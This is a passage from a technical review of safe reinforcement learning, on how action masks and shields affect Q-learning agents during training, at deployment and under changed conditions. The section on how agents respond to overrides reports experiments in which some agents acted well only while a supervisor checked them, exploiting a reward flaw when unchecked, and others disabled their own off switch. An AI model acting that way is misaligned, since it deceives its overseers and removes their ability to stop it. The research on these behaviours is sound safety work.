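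Cai and colleagues' most useful test for Q-learning removes the mask from the learning target but keeps it on the agent's actions. In three games, the agent took about as long to commit its first violation as one trained with the mask in both places, but its scores collapsed midway through training and its value estimates diverged. In a milder test on six games, leaving the mask out of the target lowered scores by 13% to 33%. A schedule with few violations can therefore fail because the agent has stopped learning.

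### Recovery RL with and without its first stage

Recovery RL combines the two orders when training the mask. Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the safety critic and recovery policy on deliberate failures, then keep updating both while the agent learns its task. Skipping the first stage amounts to joint training, and freezing the mask after it amounts to two-stage training. Their test of both changes on the block task is therefore the closest to a direct comparison of the two orders. Two-stage training did better in that test, since freezing the mask did far less harm than skipping the first stage.

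But the score in that test leaves out the first stage's violations. It divides the number of successes during task training by the number of violations, after adding one to each. The deliberate failures come on top:

| Task | First-stage transitions | Of which violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
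| Removing a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Removing a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

On Navigation 1, the agent almost never violated a constraint while learning its task, but only after 455 violations in the first stage.

Counting these can reverse the ranking. Suppose the two-stage version of the block task ended with 300 successes and 20 violations, and the joint version with 300 successes and 100 violations. The two-stage version would score 301/21, or 14.3, and the joint version 301/101, or 3.0. With the 363 earlier violations included, the two-stage score drops to 0.8. The result also depends on how large the first stage is. At the same rate of failure, the 1,000 transitions that were enough for this task would contain about 18 violations, and the two-stage version would score 7.7 and win again. (The success and violation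 counts here are invented, and only the first-stage figures come from the experiment.)

The same omission affects the comparison with other methods. Every method with a safety critic received the deliberate failures, but the agent that learned only from penalties did not. Its violation count therefore starts from zero, while the other counts start from several hundred.

More first-stage violations don't guarantee a better mask. On the surgical robot, the critic trained on 649 first-stage violations but still didn't trigger the recovery policy before any of the later ones.

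Thananjeyan and colleagues used SAC for the task policy and replaced dangerous actions instead of masking them, so even this comparison is only indirect evidence about DQNs. No one appears to have published an experiment that tries both orders on the same Q-learning task and counts the violations in both stages. Westley and Rens trained their Q-learning mask only before training the agent, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs only alongside the agent, on a different task.

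## Whether safety holds after training

An agent may finish training without a violation simply because its mask blocked every dangerous choice. Whether it stays safe afterwards depends on what the designer does with the mask at deployment.

| At deployment | What safety rests on | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the mask | low Q-values for the actions the mask used to block | the agent picks an action it never learned about |
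| Keep the mask fixed | no false allows in the states the agent reaches | the agent finds a false allow that earns high reward |
| Keep updating the mask | the mask learning about new dangers in time | a violation comes before the mask has learned, or an update removes a correct block |

### Removing the mask

A designer may have to remove the mask because it depends on a human, a simulator or a model that the deployed system lacks. The agent then chooses among all actions, including some it has never taken.

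The network's Q-values for these untried actions are meaningless extrapolations. In the bridge example, if Q(P, jump) happens to be 11 while Q(P, cross) is correct at 10, the agent jumps as soon as the mask is gone.

A large task has many such values. Suppose the agent's route passes through 20 states with one blocked action each, and each blocked action has a 10% chance of having a higher value than the best allowed action. The agent then has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of completing the route without taking a blocked action.

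An agent with accurate values will still act unsafely without the mask if the reward favours the unsafe action. If the buffer also holds jumps from before the designer added the mask, the network correctly estimates the jump's value as 20, and the unmasked agent always jumps. The agent needs a training signal that marks blocked actions as bad, such as a penalty for proposing them.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested such penalties on a DQN that played a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. The probabilistic shield used a model of the game rather than being learned, and it looked only a short way ahead. An "informed" version also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action, the same as for losing a game.

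A reckless agent was trained in four ways, with rewards that encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one at a threshold of 0.01.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 870 | 913 |
| plain, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| informed, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| informed, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

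After training, all four agents did about equally well with the shield on, and none lost through a collision. When the shield was off, the agent trained without one did best. Adding penalties to shielded training closed less than half of the gap between that agent and the one trained with the plain shield. During training, however, every shielded agent had earned more reward than the unshielded one.

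Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too far ahead of the collision for the agent to learn what the danger is. Another possible reason is that the shield kept the agent out of the positions just before a crash, so an agent that makes one mistake without its shield lands in a position where it has never learned what to do. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one when deployed.

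Training without a mask does not reliably produce a safe agent. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded Q-learning agent was penalized for crashing but still learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes on a task with checkpoints near a gravity well.

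A master's thesis from Delft had more success with removing the mask. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a Double DQN to drive behind other vehicles on a straight road in a simulator. A hand-built shield predicted the next state and overruled actions that led to an unsafe one. Zoon tried two ways of teaching the agent to stop proposing such actions:

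- **Fabricated experiences.** Whenever the shield overrules the agent's first choice, the program adds an invented transition to the replay buffer, in which that action ends the episode with the penalty for a collision.
- **An extra loss term.** The program adds λ Σ exp(β Qᵢ) / Σ exp(β Qⱼ) to the usual loss, where i runs over the overruled actions and j over all actions. The fraction is close to 1 when the overruled actions have the highest values and close to 0 when they have the lowest, so training pushes them down the ranking.

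Five agents of each kind then drove 100 test episodes each.

| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shield and fabricated experiences | off | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| shield and extra loss | off | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| shield only | off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 |
| shield only | on | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| no shield | off | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 |

When the agent trained with the shield alone, the shield was still overruling about one in three of its proposed actions at the end of training. That agent's collision rate varied widely, which fits Zoon's explanation that the Q-values of potentially unsafe actions are "quite random" if the agent has no experience of them. Agents trained with either teaching method were safer without a shield than the agent that had learned from real collisions. One reason may be that the shield overruled actions more often than an unshielded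 agent crashed, which gave the network more examples of unsafe actions.

The test was fairly short. At 6 metres per second and no more than 30 seconds per episode, five agents cover at most 90 km. An agent that collided once every 30 km on average would still have a 5% chance of driving 90 km without a collision. Zoon also kept the best of three saved networks from each training run and replaced one run in which the extra loss had failed numerically.

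The driving task was also much simpler than Snake. Its main danger was approaching the vehicle ahead too fast, so a modest number of penalised proposals could cover most dangerous situations. In Snake, the danger depends on the positions of two moving bodies.

### Replacing the true mask with a learned one

Another option is to train the agent under a true mask and deploy it with a learned one. The evidence comes from policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, so it applies only indirectly to DQNs. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tests what happens when the mask is absent after training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without a mask also causes problems.

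Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase, and the action "descend" works only there. Every useless attempt in the corridor lowers the probability of "descend". Because all states share the network's weights, it also lowers that probability at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability at the staircase is at most

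e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression from all updates so far. With 43 actions the probability starts at 2.3%, and K = 5 caps it at 0.016%. In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames.

A mask prevents this suppression, but the network then never learns to recognise when an action is valid. On Craftax, an agent trained with the true mask scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added a classifier that learned during training to predict the true mask. That agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, about the same as the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without a mask.

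The classifier succeeded when its training loss gave more weight to the errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. With a standard loss that ignored the agent's preferences, the score under the predicted mask was only 21.2.

The classifier learned from a complete set of correct labels, which a learned safety mask rarely has. Many of the invalid actions in these games also just have no effect. The proof covers action probabilities, not Q-values, but penalties for blocked actions could similarly lower the values of safe actions in other states through a DQN's shared weights.

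### Keeping the mask fixed

If the mask stays on, the agent can take an unsafe action only through a false allow or a bad fallback. False allows are more dangerous than the mask's error rate suggests, because the agent learns to choose the ones that earn high reward. When the mask correctly blocks a high-value unsafe action, the agent tries the next best action, and so on until it reaches one that is safe or wrongly allowed.

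Suppose a task has 200 unsafe actions, each worth more to the agent than its best safe plan, and the mask wrongly allows each one with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it allows at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| False-allow rate | 20 tempting actions | 200 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

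A mask that blocks 99% of the tempting unsafe actions can still let the agent commit a violation in every episode. This happens if the agent can reach even one unsafe action that the mask wrongly allows from every starting point, and has learned that action's value.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all 200 actions involve the same kind of slope, and the mask either recognises that slope or doesn't, there is only a 1% chance that any action gets through, but if one does, all 200 do. Most masks probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Errors are also more likely in states that the mask's training data did not cover, as in the Road Runner experiment with human blocking.

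The same selection occurs in agents that maximise reward under a limit on cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a cost critic severely underestimated the actual costs over 100 test episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found that several methods consistently underestimated costs. High-reward actions that exceed the cost limit then look safe, so the agent chooses them.

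One remedy is to judge each action by a pessimistic estimate of its risk. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound, which rises as their estimates diverge. Suppose five critics estimate an action's risk at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14. The average is 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. Adding one standard deviation raises the estimate to 0.12, and the mask blocks it. Using the higher estimate leaves the agent fewer actions, and it doesn't help when all the critics make the same mistake.

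A designer can also add a mask only at deployment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a Q-learning agent that may be unsafe because reality differs from its simulator. Its shield has a guarantee, but the paper warns that such shields can force the agent into poor behaviour or make it oscillate at the edge of the safe region. The agent may also plan to take actions that the mask will block, as it does with an unmasked target. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter in both training and deployment, and calls this critical because the agent learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

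### How different agents respond to overrides

Not every learning rule teaches an agent to avoid overrides. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four rules when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose:

- **Q-learning** converges to the values of the original problem, as if nobody ever intervened.
- **Virtual Sarsa** does the same. Sarsa's target uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum, and in this version it is an action the agent itself would choose.
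- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that was actually executed. The agent takes later overrides into account but ignores the possibility of an override on its current choice, so it steers towards states with fewer interventions.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. They adapt fully to overrides, including by deceiving the supervisor.

In one of their tests, the agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

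All 100 Q-learning agents chose reality over the simulation and tried to exploit the flaw there, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa exploited the flaw in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

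In another test, agents could disable their own off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did so, while Q-learning left the switch alone. But ignoring overrides can also be harmful. In a test where drinking whisky made an agent's later actions partly random, the Q-learning agent drank it and the other two avoided it.

The Q-learning result requires a table of values, an unmasked maximum in the target, and that every action be executed repeatedly in every state. A strict mask violates the last condition because blocked actions are never executed. A masked target also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the bridge example has a second bridge that leads to another jump worth 15, and the mask correctly blocks the first jump but wrongly allows the second.

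With a masked target, the second bridge is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, more than the detour's 12, so the agent takes the second bridge and falls. With an unmasked target and an accurate value of 20 for the first jump, the agent prefers the first bridge, finds the jump blocked and crosses safely for a return of 9. It avoids the fall only because it wrongly plans on a jump that the mask blocks. The masked target makes the agent better at finding rewarding plans under the mask, including plans that rely on a false allow.

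### Updating the mask after deployment

A mask that keeps learning after deployment has the same weaknesses as it does during joint training. It usually corrects a false allow only after a violation, and its false blocks tend to last.

Updating the shield more often doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* varied how often the shield changed during training and measured the final policies, averaged over 100 runs. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with updates every 2,000. In the gravity task, the more frequent updates led to fewer unsafe episodes (0.0%, compared with 8.2%) but also far less reward (−2.3, compared with 12.9).

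The aircraft result may occur because the shield's risk estimates are pessimistic for actions with little data. If the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, the estimates for that route would become precise, and it would look relatively safe. The shield would then keep the agent on this route even if an unexplored one were safer. These agents used tabular Q-learning, and their random steps ignored the shield, so they collected more varied data than a deployed agent would.

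Each update also replaces the mask the designer tested. One precaution is to add blocks as soon as new evidence supports them, but to test any update that removes a block before applying it.

### When the environment changes

A fixed mask can become wrong when the environment changes. In the bridge example, if the detour freezes over after training, the mask may still allow the agent to take it, and the agent will slip there in episode after episode.

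*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) keeps the network weights fixed but gives the networks the history of recent episodes as an extra input. After one slip on the detour, such a shield could predict a higher cost there without further training. The agent has a cost budget for each episode. For each action, the shield takes the highest estimate of future cost from several critics and subtracts it from the remaining budget. If the result is negative, the shield reduces the action's weight. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 keeps e^(−2), or 14%, of its weight, so the agent can still choose it.

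The proof shows that the safety margin can shrink in a single step by at most the critic's error plus a term for errors in predicting the next state. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget over a whole episode, because these errors can accumulate and the agent may still choose actions with a negative margin.

Kwon and colleagues added the shield to an existing agent that also adapts from its history. In three navigation tasks (DarkRoom, Point and Car), the obstacles and goals, which the agent couldn't see, moved from the centre of the map to the edges. In two running tasks (Ant and HalfCheetah), the target speed was new but within the training range. Each figure is an average over 100 test tasks.

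| Task | Cost without shield | Cost with shield | Return without shield | Return with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | 248 | 324 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | 253 | 154 |
| Point, after the first episodes | 4.00 | 2.99 | – | – |
| Car, after the first episodes | 2.95 | 2.37 | – | – |

In Point and Car, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded one at first. Its costs were lower from the third episode of adaptation in Point and from the second in Car, and it reached high returns earlier. In HalfCheetah, the shield cut costs by 81% but reduced the return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too cautious in HalfCheetah because its predictions of the next state were the least accurate of the five tasks.

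The method mostly kept average costs within the budget, but it failed when the budget was close to zero. A designer who wants no violations would need a budget at or near zero. The agents used an actor-critic method rather than a DQN.

### Measuring safety at deployment

The main measure should be violations per episode with exploration off, since falls caused by random steps are weak evidence about the policy the designer will deploy. The designer should run the test with and without the mask, in both familiar and changed conditions.

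| | Mask on | Mask off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training conditions | reveals false allows and bad fallback actions | shows whether the agent has learned to avoid danger itself |
| Changed conditions | shows whether the mask works in unfamiliar states | shows how much harm could follow if the mask failed |

Tests with the mask off should be run in a simulator. The Snake and driving experiments both compared the mask on and off, but neither counted violations under changed conditions. Tests under changed conditions should include states that the mask's training data did not cover. They should also include new rewards, because a different goal can lead the agent to take unsafe actions that the mask wrongly allows but that the agent previously had little reason to take.

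If the agent or the mask adapts after deployment, the results should show violations episode by episode. An average over the whole test can hide a dangerous start, such as the higher early costs in Point and Car. The results should also include reward and the share of steps that needed the fallback action.

The test also needs enough episodes. If an agent has no violations in n independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n per episode, at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. Those episodes need varied starting states, because with exploration off and no randomness in the environment, the agent repeats the same episode from the same start.
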